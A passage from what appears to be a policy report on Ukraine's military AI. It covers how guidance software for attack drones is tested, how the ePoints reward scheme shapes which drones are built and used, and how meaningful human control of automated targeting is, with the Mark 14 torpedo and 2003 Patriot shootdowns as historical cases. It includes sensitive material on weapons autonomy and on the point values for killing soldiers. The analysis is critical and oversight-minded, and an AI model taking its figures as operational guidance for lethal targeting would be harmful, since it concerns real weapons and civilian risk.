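The published criteria for the September trial cover hits on the right vehicle but do not mention other vehicles. A module that would have pursued a passing ambulance could therefore score as well as one that would have ignored it.

It is also unclear what the software had to do. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* describes the drones as acquiring the target "independently". The trial may have tested last-mile guidance or whether the software could find a target by itself. With only one vehicle on the range, both would produce the same score. The ministry says that a person still decides on the strike, which suggests the trial tested last-mile guidance, but having a few vans moving on the range as well would have shown how much depended on that person.

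Software that follows a target's image may switch to a similar vehicle that passes in front of it, and software that searches for targets may pick the wrong object from the start. Testers need far more trials to show that such false engagements are rare than to show that a drone usually hits.

Suppose a module makes a false engagement in a fraction q of the trials where it could. The chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that q is below 1 percent, a tester needs that chance to be no more than 5 percent when q equals 1 percent:

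0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299.

About 300 error-free trials would therefore be enough. Showing an error rate below 5 percent would take 59 trials, and below 0.1 percent almost 3,000. The September trial had at most 21 attempts. Even if every attempt had included a civilian car and no drone had gone near it, the result would have ruled out only error rates above 13 percent for the firms together and above 63 percent for any single firm.

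A 1 percent error rate permits many errors in a war on this scale. If software guided 5 percent of the roughly 200,000 drone strikes that the ministry verified in June, it guided 10,000 that month, and a 1 percent error rate would mean about 100 false engagements. The true number could be much lower where civilians have fled and almost every vehicle is military, or higher on a supply road in an occupied town. Testers therefore have to report what else was in view along with the error rate, and 300 passes over the same tractor on the same sunny morning would not count as 300 independent trials.

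### Testing in combat

Ukraine also tests weapons by using them against Russian forces, and since July 2025 it has offered this testing to foreign companies. Brave1 launched the programme, "Test in Ukraine", at a conference in Wiesbaden. It is for makers of drones, jamming equipment, AI products and other weapons from allied countries. A company sends its product, trains the users online and waits for Ukrainian troops to try it and report back, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025). UNITED24 Media's *Want to test your drone in combat* reports that companies can also run the tests themselves in combat zones. The programme offers test ranges as well as the front.

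About 45 foreign firms had applied to test weapons in Ukraine by August 2025, according to Defense Mirror's *Some 45 Foreign Firms Apply To Test Weapons in Ukraine*. Andriy Hrytsenyuk, the head of Brave1, told them they would not have to wait months for permits. Larger companies have followed. In mid-2026, Airbus Defence and Space signed a memorandum with Brave1 to test its technology in Ukraine, according to РБК-Україна's *Airbus тестуватиме свої технології в Україні*.

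Combat exposes weapons to conditions that a test range cannot easily reproduce. Russian jammers change frequency, crews are tired, batteries freeze, and a pilot wearing gloves may be unable to use a menu. The enemy also adapts, so a module that worked in May may fail in July. No ministry could write a test programme that covers all of this, and a company that receives a soldier's complaint within days can fix a fault before it reaches thousands of drones.

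Error rates are harder to learn this way. Crews choose when to fly a new weapon and probably pick targets that suit it. Crews also do not know how many civilian vehicles the software saw and correctly ignored. Guidance software matters most after the radio link fails, when the crew is least likely to see what the drone hit. Unless a second drone is watching, a strike on a farmer's van and a harmless crash in a field may both be recorded as a lost drone.

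The little that reaches the public is also selective. In May 2026 the Dutch company FIDUCIAL Defense tested an automated targeting system on a Ukrainian interceptor called Vovkulaka. The work took a weekend. Brave1's announcement, reported in UNITED24 Media's *Dutch Company FIDUCIAL Defense Tests AI Drone Target Acquisition System in Ukraine*, said the system had shown "high efficiency" in detecting, tracking and automatically intercepting aerial targets, but gave no number of launches, hits or errors. Better data may well exist, since Brave1 promises its partners detailed reports, according to Euronews' *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine* (2025). But both Brave1 and the firm have more to gain from publishing a success than a failure.

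A company that sends soldiers a prototype risks the prototype and perhaps its reputation. The soldiers risk their lives if the weapon fails during an attack or gives away their position, and civilians near the front may be hit by a machine whose error rate nobody knows. The troops do get equipment they might never otherwise see and can influence its design, so the arrangement isn't simply exploitation. Soldiers short of weapons may think the risk worth taking, but nobody has asked the civilians whether they accept it.

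### The torpedo that passed its tests

The United States Navy entered the Second World War with its newest submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, barely tested. The torpedo was meant to run under an enemy ship and explode beneath the keel when a magnetic sensor detected the hull. A torpedo then cost about $10,000, roughly the price of a fighter plane without its engine, according to the Naval Submarine League. The Navy was short of money and torpedoes, so it ran no pre-war tests with production torpedoes against real targets. According to WW2DB's *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo*, the only live firings of the magnetic exploder were two shots at an old submarine in 1926, using earlier versions of the device, and one failed to explode.

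In its exercises, the Navy replaced the torpedo's warhead with a dummy and its magnetic sensor with an upward-facing camera. Testers counted a success if the camera showed that the torpedo had passed under the ship (Cox, 2017, *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*). The exercises showed that the torpedo could be aimed, but everyone took them to show that it would also sink ships.

Crews found out otherwise within weeks. On 24 December 1941 the submarine Sargo attacked four targets, and none of its torpedoes hit. Other captains reported similar results. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, blamed the captains. Some lost their commands for supposed incompetence or timidity, though Cox concedes that a few may have deserved it.

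Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Australia, tested how deep the torpedoes ran without waiting for the Bureau's approval. On 20 June 1942, his men hung a fishing net in a bay at Albany and fired torpedoes at it from 850 yards. One set to run at ten feet cut a hole at 25 feet, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*. Across all the tests, the torpedoes ran about 11 feet deeper than set. By then, Pacific Fleet submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes with little success. The Bureau disputed the method until Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened. In August it accepted that the torpedoes ran ten feet too deep.

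The Bureau had missed most of the error because its depth recorder shared the torpedo's flaw. The torpedo measured its depth by the water pressure on its skin, but water flowing past a fast torpedo lowers the pressure there, so the torpedo registered a shallower depth than its true one and steered down. The recorder in the test head also measured pressure, at a spot where the flow lowered it by almost the same amount, so it showed the torpedo running at the intended depth. Firing through a net avoids this error because the net doesn't rely on pressure to show depth. Makers of recognition software can make the same mistake if they test it on pictures labelled by similar software, because the labels then repeat the errors the test is supposed to find.

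Correcting the depth revealed another fault. The magnetic exploder often went off too early or not at all, partly because the earth's magnetic field slopes differently in different parts of the world and the Navy had developed the device at Newport, Rhode Island. The Pacific Fleet switched it off on 24 June 1943. Crews then relied on the contact exploder, but many torpedoes struck ships without exploding. Lockwood had torpedoes fired at a cliff in Hawaii, and an examination of a dud showed that a square hit at the Mark 14's high speed bent the pins that guided the firing mechanism, so the best shots were the most likely to fail. Lighter parts fixed the problem, and by early 1944 the Mark 14 was reliable. It stayed in service until 1980.

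Combat reports are useful for detecting that a weapon is faulty but unreliable for measuring how often it fails. American submarine crews were right about the faults in their torpedoes, but they overstated their sinkings. They fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942 and claimed 211 sinkings, which post-war analysis of Japanese records reduced to 109, according to Defense Media Network. That is about 13 torpedoes per ship sunk, rather than the seven implied by the crews' claims. Some captains also secretly disabled the magnetic exploder, then exaggerated the size of their targets to justify firing more torpedoes at each.

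Ukraine has avoided much of what made the torpedo scandal last so long. Newport had a monopoly on American torpedoes and kept the exploder so secret that some of its users did not fully understand it, whereas Ukrainian brigades can choose among hundreds of makers and talk to them directly. A drone that regularly missed would lose its customers in far less than two years. But the feedback that improves hit rates in Ukraine may do very little about errors that harm civilians. The captains complained because their targets were still afloat, while a drone crew that engages the wrong target has no such reason to complain and often sees no sign of the error.

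### When waiting costs lives

Ukrainian officials reply to calls for more testing that soldiers die while they wait for weapons, which is a serious objection. The hit rates behind the earlier cost table give a rough idea of the loss. For every 1,000 drones flown, guidance adds about 190 hits on the cautious estimate for Jajcay's team and 625 on CSIS's figures. If a peacetime procedure delayed the software by three months, a force flying 1,000 drones a month would score between about 570 and 1,900 fewer hits. The ministry was right to abandon a procedure that took so long.

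On the same figures, a two-day delay would lose only 13 to 42 hits, once, and two days is a plausible time for flying the 30 attempts in the longer trial above. In the imagined market where half of the modules are weak, buying a weak one loses 300 hits in every 1,000 flights, and the longer trial lowers the chance of that from 36 to 9 percent. This saves an average of about 80 hits per 1,000 drones, every month. The gain would be close to zero if almost every module on the market were good, but nobody can know whether they are without testing them.

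The Navy's excuse about cost doesn't apply here either. At $480 each, 30 guided drones cost $14,400. The state's online marketplace listed 46 AI products in September, and testing each with 30 flights would use fewer than 1,400 drones, a tiny fraction of Ukraine's annual output. Range time and skilled testers are probably scarcer than drones, so it makes sense to start with products that steer towards a target and leave out those that only stabilise a picture.

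Several tests would fit within the ten working days that the ministry already allows itself:

- Replay: the ministry runs each module on recorded video that includes civilian vehicles, ruined equipment and decoys, and counts what it would have attacked. Ukraine holds some five million frames of combat footage in a protected system and is letting up to 12 British companies train models there, as Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, reports. Three hundred separate scenes would take a computer minutes. The ministry would have to keep those scenes out of the training data and count scenes rather than frames, since a thousand frames of one truck amount to a single case. It might also have to film civilian traffic specially.
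- Crossing traffic: on the range, a van drives between the drone and the armoured vehicle after the software has locked on. A reusable drone that turns away before impact can repeat this dozens of times a day.
- Empty range: for software that looks for its own targets, testers send the drone over an area with civilian vehicles and nothing else. The right number of attacks is zero.
- Retesting after updates: whenever a maker changes its recognition software, the ministry replays the same scenes, plus some new ones so that the maker can't tune the software to the test.
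- Watching a sample of strikes: a second drone films strikes picked at random before launch, including those where the first drone loses its link. This is the only test on the list that measures errors under real conditions, and it is the most expensive, because it takes crews and aircraft away from other work.

Crews also need a way to report a suspected fault to someone other than the maker or the office that recommended the product. Lockwood could order his own test because he was an admiral, but a drone pilot who thinks the software swerved towards the wrong car has nowhere to run one and very little time.

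## How purchasing and rewards steer developers

Ukraine has a detailed system of payments that determines which drones sell, and makers decide what to build partly by watching sales. When CSIS studied the issue, the country had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. The payments therefore influence how much autonomy reaches the front at least as much as written rules do.

### The 80/20 rule

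In March 2026 Fedorov signed an order that reserves 80 percent of the state's drone money for drones that have proved themselves in combat data and 20 percent for new designs to try out in combat, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence changes approach to drone procurement*. The General Staff no longer names products. Instead, products are now selected using a ranking based on confirmed strikes, what units choose to buy for themselves, and records in two military systems, DELTA and Mission Control. Fedorov said the system won't generate demand for a drone that doesn't fly or hit anything.

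People still decide what the ranking counts, so the ministry overstates when it says the new method eliminates human intervention and subjective influence. Suppose units fly 10,000 of drone A and hit 2,000 targets, and fly 1,000 of drone B and hit 500. Drone A ranks first by total hits, but drone B ranks far ahead by hits per launch. The ministry's announcement lists the data sources but not the formula.

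The 20 percent exists because a new drone has no combat record and could never get one under the 80 percent rule. Makers without a state contract can also join field trials, where a good result starts the contracting process, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. Brave1 gives grants of 500,000 to 8 million hryvnias, and the ministry has offered up to 150 million per project in fields that include AI. Even the largest of these grants is worth less than a day of what units spend through the points scheme alone, which Brave1's head, Andriy Hrytsenyuk, put at about 5 billion hryvnias a month in РБК-Україна's *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд*.

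### From a burning tank to nine new drones

The points scheme is officially called Army of Drones Bonus, but soldiers know it as ePoints. It began in late 2024, according to Kabachynskyi's *How Ukraine Turned a Point-Based Rewards System Into an Effective Model*. Units earn points for confirmed results and spend them on the Brave1 Market, an online shop for military equipment.

To claim a destroyed Russian tank, a drone crew needs at least two videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). One might come from the attacking drone as it approaches, and the other from a surveillance drone filming the burning hull. The unit uploads them to DELTA, the forces' shared digital picture of the battlefield. Analysts in an anonymous office block in Kyiv then check the footage and decide whether the tank was destroyed or only hit, as the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers,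 win points* describes. A destroyed tank earns 40 points.

Neither the ministry nor Brave1 has given a general price for a point, but Укрінформ's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) puts the National Guard's 1.7 million points at $195 million, or about $115 each. Units received 914,101 points in May, according to Petrov in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*. Dividing monthly purchases of 5 billion hryvnias by that number gives a similar price, roughly $128 a point.

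At $115 a point, the tank is worth $4,600, enough for nine Lupynis-10 guided drones at $480 each. The brigade picks them in the shop and orders directly from the maker, while the state pays and arranges delivery through DOT-Chain Defence. Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market* reports that the first unit to receive drones this way, the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, waited six days. Mukhina's *What do front-line units pick most* (2026) reports that by November 2026 goods in stock took about eight days. If the nine drones perform as CSIS's interviewees suggested, they will score six or seven hits. Those hits earn the brigade more points and raise the drone's place in the ranking used to direct the 80 percent.

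More than 400 units have used points to order over 500,000 drones, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. Brave1 Market also sells jammers, ground robots and, since March 2026, components such as optics and controllers. Units can spend points on Ukrainian FPV drones that have no supply code, according to dev.ua's *e-points 2.0*. This weakens the checks on new weapons, because public money can buy a drone that has not been through codification.

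### What a target is worth

The full list of values is secret, but officials and reporters have published many of them. The dollar figures below use $115 a point.

| Confirmed result | Points | Approximate value | Guided drones it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier wounded | 8 | $920 | 1.9 |
| Soldier killed | 12 | $1,380 | 2.9 |
| Tank disabled | 20 | $2,300 | 4.8 |
| Drone operator killed | 24 | $2,760 | 5.8 |
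| Tank destroyed | 40 | $4,600 | 9.6 |
| Rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50 | $5,750 | 12.0 |
| Soldier captured | 120 | $13,800 | 28.8 |

NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills* gives the value for a wounded soldier. The values for operators and prisoners follow from the rules that an operator counts twice as much as a soldier killed and a prisoner ten times as much.

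The reward for killing a soldier rose from two points to six by July 2025, and the government doubled it that September. Destroying a tank earned almost seven times as many points as killing a soldier in mid-2025, and now earns just over three times as many. Hrytsenyuk says the values changed because Russia pulled its vehicles back from the front and sent small groups of infantry forward instead. Ukrainian officials say drones killed or disabled more than 35,200 Russian soldiers in April 2026. If the toll was similar in May, attacks on soldiers earned between about a third and almost half of that month's points.

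Raising the reward for strikes on infantry makes software that can find people more profitable for developers, although mistakes are hardest to avoid in this kind of recognition. An armoured vehicle has a regular outline and is rarely civilian, whereas a person covers few pixels and may be a farmer, a medic or a soldier trying to surrender.

### Whether guidance earns extra

None of the published values gives more points for a strike because software guided it. The closest is a multiplier for "innovative use" of unmanned systems in the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system*, but the announcement doesn't mention AI guidance or say what counts as innovative. The ministry encouraged autonomy more directly in early December 2026, when it set the reward for shooting down Russia's jet-powered attack drones at five times that for ordinary Shaheds. Finance.ua (2026) reports in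 *Військові отримуватимуть єБали за знищення реактивних «шахедів»* that the ministry wants units to use fast interceptors and autonomous turrets. The reward is for the type of target, but it encourages autonomy because people may be too slow to hit these drones.

Units hardly need a bonus for using guidance, because it already earns them points by raising the hit rate. The following figures for attacks on infantry use the prices and CSIS hit rates from the earlier cost table, and generously assume that every hit kills and is filmed by two cameras. An ordinary piloted drone earns back an average of $172, or 40 cents per dollar spent, while a guided one earns $1,035, or $2.16 per dollar. A unit with average pilots would therefore run down its stock by flying piloted drones and build it up by flying guided ones. The gap is narrower for a skilled crew such as Jajcay's, which would earn $1.36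 per dollar without guidance and about $1.78 with it. The software probably also does worse against a single soldier than against a truck, so its real advantage in attacks on infantry is likely to be smaller.

### What the score leaves out

None of the published values is negative. A drone that hits a civilian car presumably earns nothing, exactly like a drone that misses, and the unit loses only the drone. Consider a guided drone that costs $480 and hits 75 percent of the time, and a figure on the screen who may or may not be a soldier. If a soldier's death is worth $1,380, attacking pays whenever the chance that he is a soldier exceeds

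480 / (0.75 × 1,380) ≈ 46 percent.

A crew that cared only about points would therefore attack people who were more likely to be civilians than soldiers, even though humanitarian law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Crews also have orders, training and consciences, and no published evidence shows that they act on this incentive.

The same gap affects how a developer sets its software. Imagine that a cautious setting produces 600 hits and 2 false engagements in 1,000 flights, because it breaks off when unsure, and a bolder one produces 700 hits and 30 false engagements. At 12 points a hit, the cautious setting earns 7,200 points and the bold one 8,400, so the bold product sells better. A deduction of P points for each false engagement would reverse the order when

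7,200 − 2P > 8,400 − 30P, or P > 43.

In this example, a penalty slightly larger than the reward for a tank would be enough to make caution the better business.

Analysts can score only what they see, so a strike far behind the front, or one after the video link has failed, earns nothing unless a second drone films it. This puts units with few surveillance drones at a disadvantage, but it gives crews a reason to film guided strikes that would otherwise leave no record. The two-video rule also protects against inflated claims like those American submarine captains made about their torpedoes.

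Footage from two cameras doesn't establish whether a strike was lawful. The Washington Post describes a clip that a National Guard brigade submitted for points in April 2026. A Russian soldier notices the drone when it is almost on him, throws his hands above his head and starts to run. The second video shows his body. The newspaper read the gesture as panic, and it may have been, but raised hands can also mean surrender. Under the published criteria, points depend on whether the soldier was hit and how badly. The large reward for prisoners gives units a reason to accept surrender, but they can't easily do so with a single-use drone in its last second of flight.

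Some useful work has no target to film. If a jamming crew makes ten Russian drones lose their way, it may have no wreck to record. The government has gradually widened the scheme to cover reconnaissance, evacuation and deliveries by ground robots, but someone has to notice that a task is missing before it can be added. Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Washington Post that killing infantry alone wouldn't win the war, and he gave more weight to strikes deeper behind the front. In January 2026 the ministry was planning to adjust points for range, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*. That change would partly address his concern.

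Soldiers have also criticized the rewards. One who gave his name as Dymytro told the BBC that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits, and that some deliberately attacked vehicles already out of action to earn more. There is no good excuse for fighting over credit, but some repeat strikes make sense because the enemy can tow away and repair a damaged tank.

The points system also concentrates equipment in the units that score highest. The SBU's Special Operations Centre "A" earned 11 percent of all points in May, worth about $11.6 million, and the Madyar's Birds brigade earned another 7 percent. Both units are large and skilled, so they may well make the best use of more drones. But a brigade facing heavier jamming or worse weather will earn less even if its crews are equally good, and it may need the drones more. Fedorov told The Kyiv Independent that deliveries bought with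 points come on top of central supplies. This reduces the problem as long as the central supplies are adequate.

### The charge that killing has become a game

The scheme invites comparison with video games because it has points, prizes and a ranking of units. Mills (2026), in *How warfare has been ‘gamified’ in Ukraine*, treats it as an example of what researchers call the gamification of war, the use of game-like features in training and combat. Dymytro objected more bitterly, calling the scheme the result of a habit of turning everything into profit, "even our own damned death".

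Fedorov replied that the scheme is mainly about "quality data, the mathematics of war" and making limited resources go further. Every army has to decide who gets scarce drones, and the usual alternatives to points are a commander's favour or an equal share for every unit, including those that waste them. Kabachynskyi argues that points bring weapons to effective teams that few people have heard of. The rewards are also equipment for the unit, so they are quite different from a bounty. A soldier with the call sign Jack told the BBC that his exhausted comrades found the scheme "a decent motivation", while another, Snake, said points wouldn't stop people fleeing from the military.

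Fedorov also said that motivation visibly changes when the values change. Reported casualties fit this but don't prove it. Ukrainian units reported more than 18,000 enemy soldiers eliminated by drones in September 2025, the month the reward doubled, according to Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*. The figure for April 2026 was nearly twice as high. But the April figure includes soldiers who were only disabled, which the September figure may not. Russia was also sending more infantry forward in small groups, which would have raised the toll whatever the reward.

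If Fedorov is right, though, the omissions are more serious. A scheme that can shift crews' attention from tanks to infantry within months could also make them more careful about civilians, and so far nobody has announced a reward for that. Renaming the scheme or abolishing its leaderboard would make it less distasteful, but the bold software setting would still earn more than the cautious one.

### What else a purchaser could require

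Since August 2026, military units have been able to order drones for specific tasks through the Brave1 Market, choosing features such as the type of radio link, camera and payload, according to Delo.ua's *Військові зможуть замовляти дрони під конкретні завдання через Brave1 Market*. The state could also use the market to set conditions on guidance software.

The state could start by requiring logs from the systems it buys. An FPV drone destroys its own memory when it explodes, so the record has to be kept on the ground. The pilot's station could save the software version, the image at the moment of lock-on, how the software classified the target, and the last frames before the link failed. These logs would not show the final seconds after a lost link, but they would show what the pilot approved. Reusable bomber drones and ground robots could bring back a full record.

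Getting units to report errors is harder, because they upload their own videos. If the ministry deducted 43 points from a crew for every false engagement, crews would stop uploading videos of them. It would be better to penalize the maker, by lowering the product's place in the ranking, and to give crews a tenth of a point for every complete flight record, whatever the result. At that rate, 1,000 records would cost about $11,500 and earn a brigade some two dozen guided drones. The ministry would also learn how many launches failed, which it needs to know to rank drones by hits per launch. Crews could still leave out their worst mistakes, so inspectors would have to compare a random sample of the records with the number of drones each unit has used up.

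The ministry could also limit what guidance software attacks, without banning anything, by awarding points for a guided strike only if the software had passed a test on that type of target. A crew using software tested only on armoured vehicles would earn no points for attacking people with it until the software had also passed a trial with civilians and surrendering soldiers in view. A crew under attack could still use it without earning points, but the software's maker would have a strong commercial reason to ask for the trial.

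## What the human decides, and strikes where no human chose the target

Neither the published point values nor the published criteria for the September trial penalise an attack on the wrong vehicle, so Ukraine relies on a person to prevent such attacks. The Ministry of Defence's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. The protection this gives depends on what the person can see, how long they have to look, and whether they can still refuse or call off the attack.

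Accounts of the rule differ. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a ban on using AI in the final stage of an interception. That can't be literally right, since the ministry buys software that steers drones in that stage. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting of humans, which would still let software choose among vehicles and aircraft. UNITED24 Media adds that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. The rule may be clear to a commander who has the text, but outsiders can't tell whether a given weapon breaks it.

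### What a person approves

The pilot of an FPV drone with last-mile guidance sees the target on live video and can refuse it by not locking on. After lock-on, the pilot can break off the attack only while the radio link holds. A strike can therefore count as human-approved whether the pilot watched until impact or saw nothing after lock-on.

An analyst who confirms or rejects what a decision-support system has marked in a video sees less. If artillery then fires at the resulting symbol on the map, the analyst may be the last person to look at the target. If a piloted drone is sent instead, its pilot also sees the target and can break off the attack.

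A second check catches the most mistakes when the second person doesn't rely on the first. If the analyst and the pilot each catch 80 percent of mistakes independently, 4 percent get past both. If the pilot assumes the analyst has already checked and catches 20 percent of what remains, 16 percent get through, though the record still lists two approvals for the strike.

A person can also approve a target without approving when it is attacked. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that Ukraine uses small groups of drones whose software, made by the startup Swarmer, works out which drone attacks first and when. A bus may arrive after the person approves the target but before the drones attack.

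### Twelve thousand detections a week

The ministry's Avengers software, which feeds the DELTA battlefield picture, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera footage, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. People confirm the targets and decide which ones to use scarce ammunition on, and Ukrainian officials say the software is meant to filter, not to replace human judgement. The Cipher Brief asks at what point analysts become too exhausted to re-examine what they approve, so that their confirmation is no longer real.

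The average workload is manageable. At 30 seconds per detection, 12,000 detections a week take 100 analyst-hours, so one post staffed around the clock would be idle 40 percent of the time. At three minutes each, they take 600 hours, which is the work of 15 people on 40-hour weeks, or about four on duty at any moment. An army of this size can find that many analysts. Most strikes also don't depend on Avengers. Ukrainian drones made about 47,000 verified strikes a week in June, so the software would account for only about a quarter of them even if every detection were a different vehicle and led to its own strike.

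Detections don't arrive evenly, though. Say a quarter of an average day's total, about 430, comes in one hour during a Russian assault. Four analysts who take three minutes per check can review 80 of them in that hour. Because new detections keep arriving, they would need more than 14 hours to clear the backlog, and by then most of the vehicles will have moved. To keep up, they would have to cut each check to 34 seconds. The unit has enough analysts for three-minute checks when the work is averaged over the day, but not in the hour when the most strikes take place and the two armies are closest together.

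Fatigue and trust have a larger effect still. Let N be the number of detections, e the share that are wrong, and c the share of the wrong ones that reviewers catch. The number of errors that get past them is

N × e × (1 − c).

| Detections that are wrong | Errors reviewers catch | Errors that get through, per 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 60 |
| 5% | 50% | 300 |
| 1% | 90% | 12 |
| 1% | 20% | 96 |

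More errors get through in the last row than in the first, although its software makes only a fifth as many mistakes. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. Someone who has just seen 99 consecutive correct boxes will find it hard to inspect the hundredth properly. An upgrade can therefore increase the number of errors that get through if reviewers relax more than the software improves.

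The numbers in the table are invented. The ministry's 70 percent figure for Avengers can't replace them because it is the share of real targets the software detects, while e depends on how many of its detections are false. Software that drew a box around every object on the screen would detect 100 percent of real targets, but it would also mark everything that wasn't a target.

The Cipher Brief proposes limiting how many priority alerts one person receives, showing reviewers how confident the software is and why, and treating approval rates near 100 percent under heavy load as a warning. The first two should help. The approval rate is harder to interpret, because if 99 percent of detections are right, a perfect reviewer also approves 99 percent. A unit could measure the catch rate, c, directly by mixing known false detections into the queue, as airports do when they insert false images of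 weapons into luggage X-rays. With 50 false detections a week, the estimate would be accurate to within about 14 percentage points after one week and about four after three months. The unit could also compare the catch rate in the first hour of a shift with that in the last.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The United States learned how dangerous nominal human control can be when its Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's account by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

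Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistaken identity is more likely, and the Army told crews in its first guidance not to use the automatic mode.

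That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through every step of an engagement. The Army was pleased with the results, then reduced the experience and training of its crews. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the known dangers of automation in air defence. Few people noticed it until after 2003, when a technical specialist on the Army's inquiry told him it had predicted everything that happened.

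On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. Patriot's computers had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence. The Tornado should have answered Patriot's coded identification signal, but the identification system failed. MIT Technology Review explains that a Patriot control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, so the crew could not easily have seen the mistake. A British report quoted by The Register (2004) also blamed inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that might have helped them recognise the Tornado.

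Commanders now wanted a second look before each launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned them to ready. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare. But in automatic mode, a battery needs no further order to fire once a launcher is ready, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

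The second look failed because the officer either did not know or had forgotten what the machine would do once he gave his order. The crew could also have aborted the interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley thought this unfair because he doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft. Without knowing that, they had little reason to abort.

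Time pressure made it harder to doubt the screen. An Iraqi Al Samoud missile took three to four minutes to reach its target, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). The slides also compare the two possible errors: failing to launch could cost thousands of lives, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would cost fewer than ten. Let p be the probability that a track is a real missile. Taking 1,000 deaths for a miss and 10 for a mistaken launch, a crew that wants to minimise expected deaths should fire when

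1,000p > 10(1 − p), or p > about 1 percent.

A crew that accepts these figures should fire even if the track is almost certainly false. This helps explain why sensible people left the system in automatic mode despite its known problems with identification. The same reasoning is a much weaker defence of the Tornado shootdown, because an anti-radiation missile threatens the battery and not a city. The numbers of lives at stake on each side were therefore far closer, and the crew needed much stronger evidence before firing.

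Patriot's error rate looks tiny as a share of allied flights but alarming as a share of its engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory body to the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles in 30 days, during which allied aircraft made some 41,000 flights. Patriot wrongly attacked two of those flights, or about one in 20,000. Those two errors made up 18 percent of its 11 engagements, a rate that a review by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. When almost everything in view is friendly, even a very low error rate can produce a large share of wrongful attacks. The same would be true of a drone hunting military lorries on a road full of civilian ones.

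The Board found that the Army had trained its operators to trust software suited to heavy missile attacks, which they were not facing. It recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing advised crews to run the systems manually. The Air Force went further and withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so losing that authority largely took Patriot out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles at the places Patriot was guarding.

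American policy had required "positive human control" of such systems for roughly 20 years when Hawley wrote, but had never clearly defined it. In his experience, officials thought little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" was enough to meet the requirement. He concluded that a badly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice. A general described the problem to his laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley also came to doubt that any amount of training would be adequate, since people are poor at staying alert for hours while a machine does the work.

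### Interceptors that automate 95 percent of the cycle

Ukraine's cheaper air-defence weapons now raise the same problem as Patriot. Chomsky reports in *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed-type UAVs* that a Brave1 company has built an interceptor drone that automates 95 percent of the cycle from launch to the destruction of a Shahed-type attack drone, and has tested it in combat in the Kharkiv region. An operator follows the targets in real time, selects one and gives the command to attack. Software then flies the interceptor to the target, identifies it, tracks it and finishes the attack.

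The percentage of steps that are automated is a poor measure of human control. If a person performs one step in a 20-step cycle, the cycle is 95 percent automated whether that person chooses the target or charges the battery. Here the operator chooses the target, so the ministry can fairly say that a human decides.

The Octopus, another Ukrainian interceptor, is harder to reconcile with the rule because, according to The Cipher Brief, it is designed to detect and destroy Russian drones without a person approving each intercept. That would break the rule as UNITED24 Media describes it, but not as Tom's Hardware describes it, because an attack drone carries no humans. The ministry could resolve this by stating publicly that uncrewed aircraft are an exception.

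There are good reasons for making one. An attack drone can't surrender, be wounded or turn out to be a civilian, so the hardest judgements that humanitarian law requires of an attacker don't arise about the target itself. A Shahed has a recognisable shape, speed and course, and where the airspace is closed to civilian flights, few harmless objects look like it. A drone that gets through may also kill people within minutes. If 40 drones come within reach over five minutes and one operator needs 15 seconds to approve each intercept, half of them get past. Two operators could approve all 40 intercepts, but 200 drones in the same five minutes would require ten.

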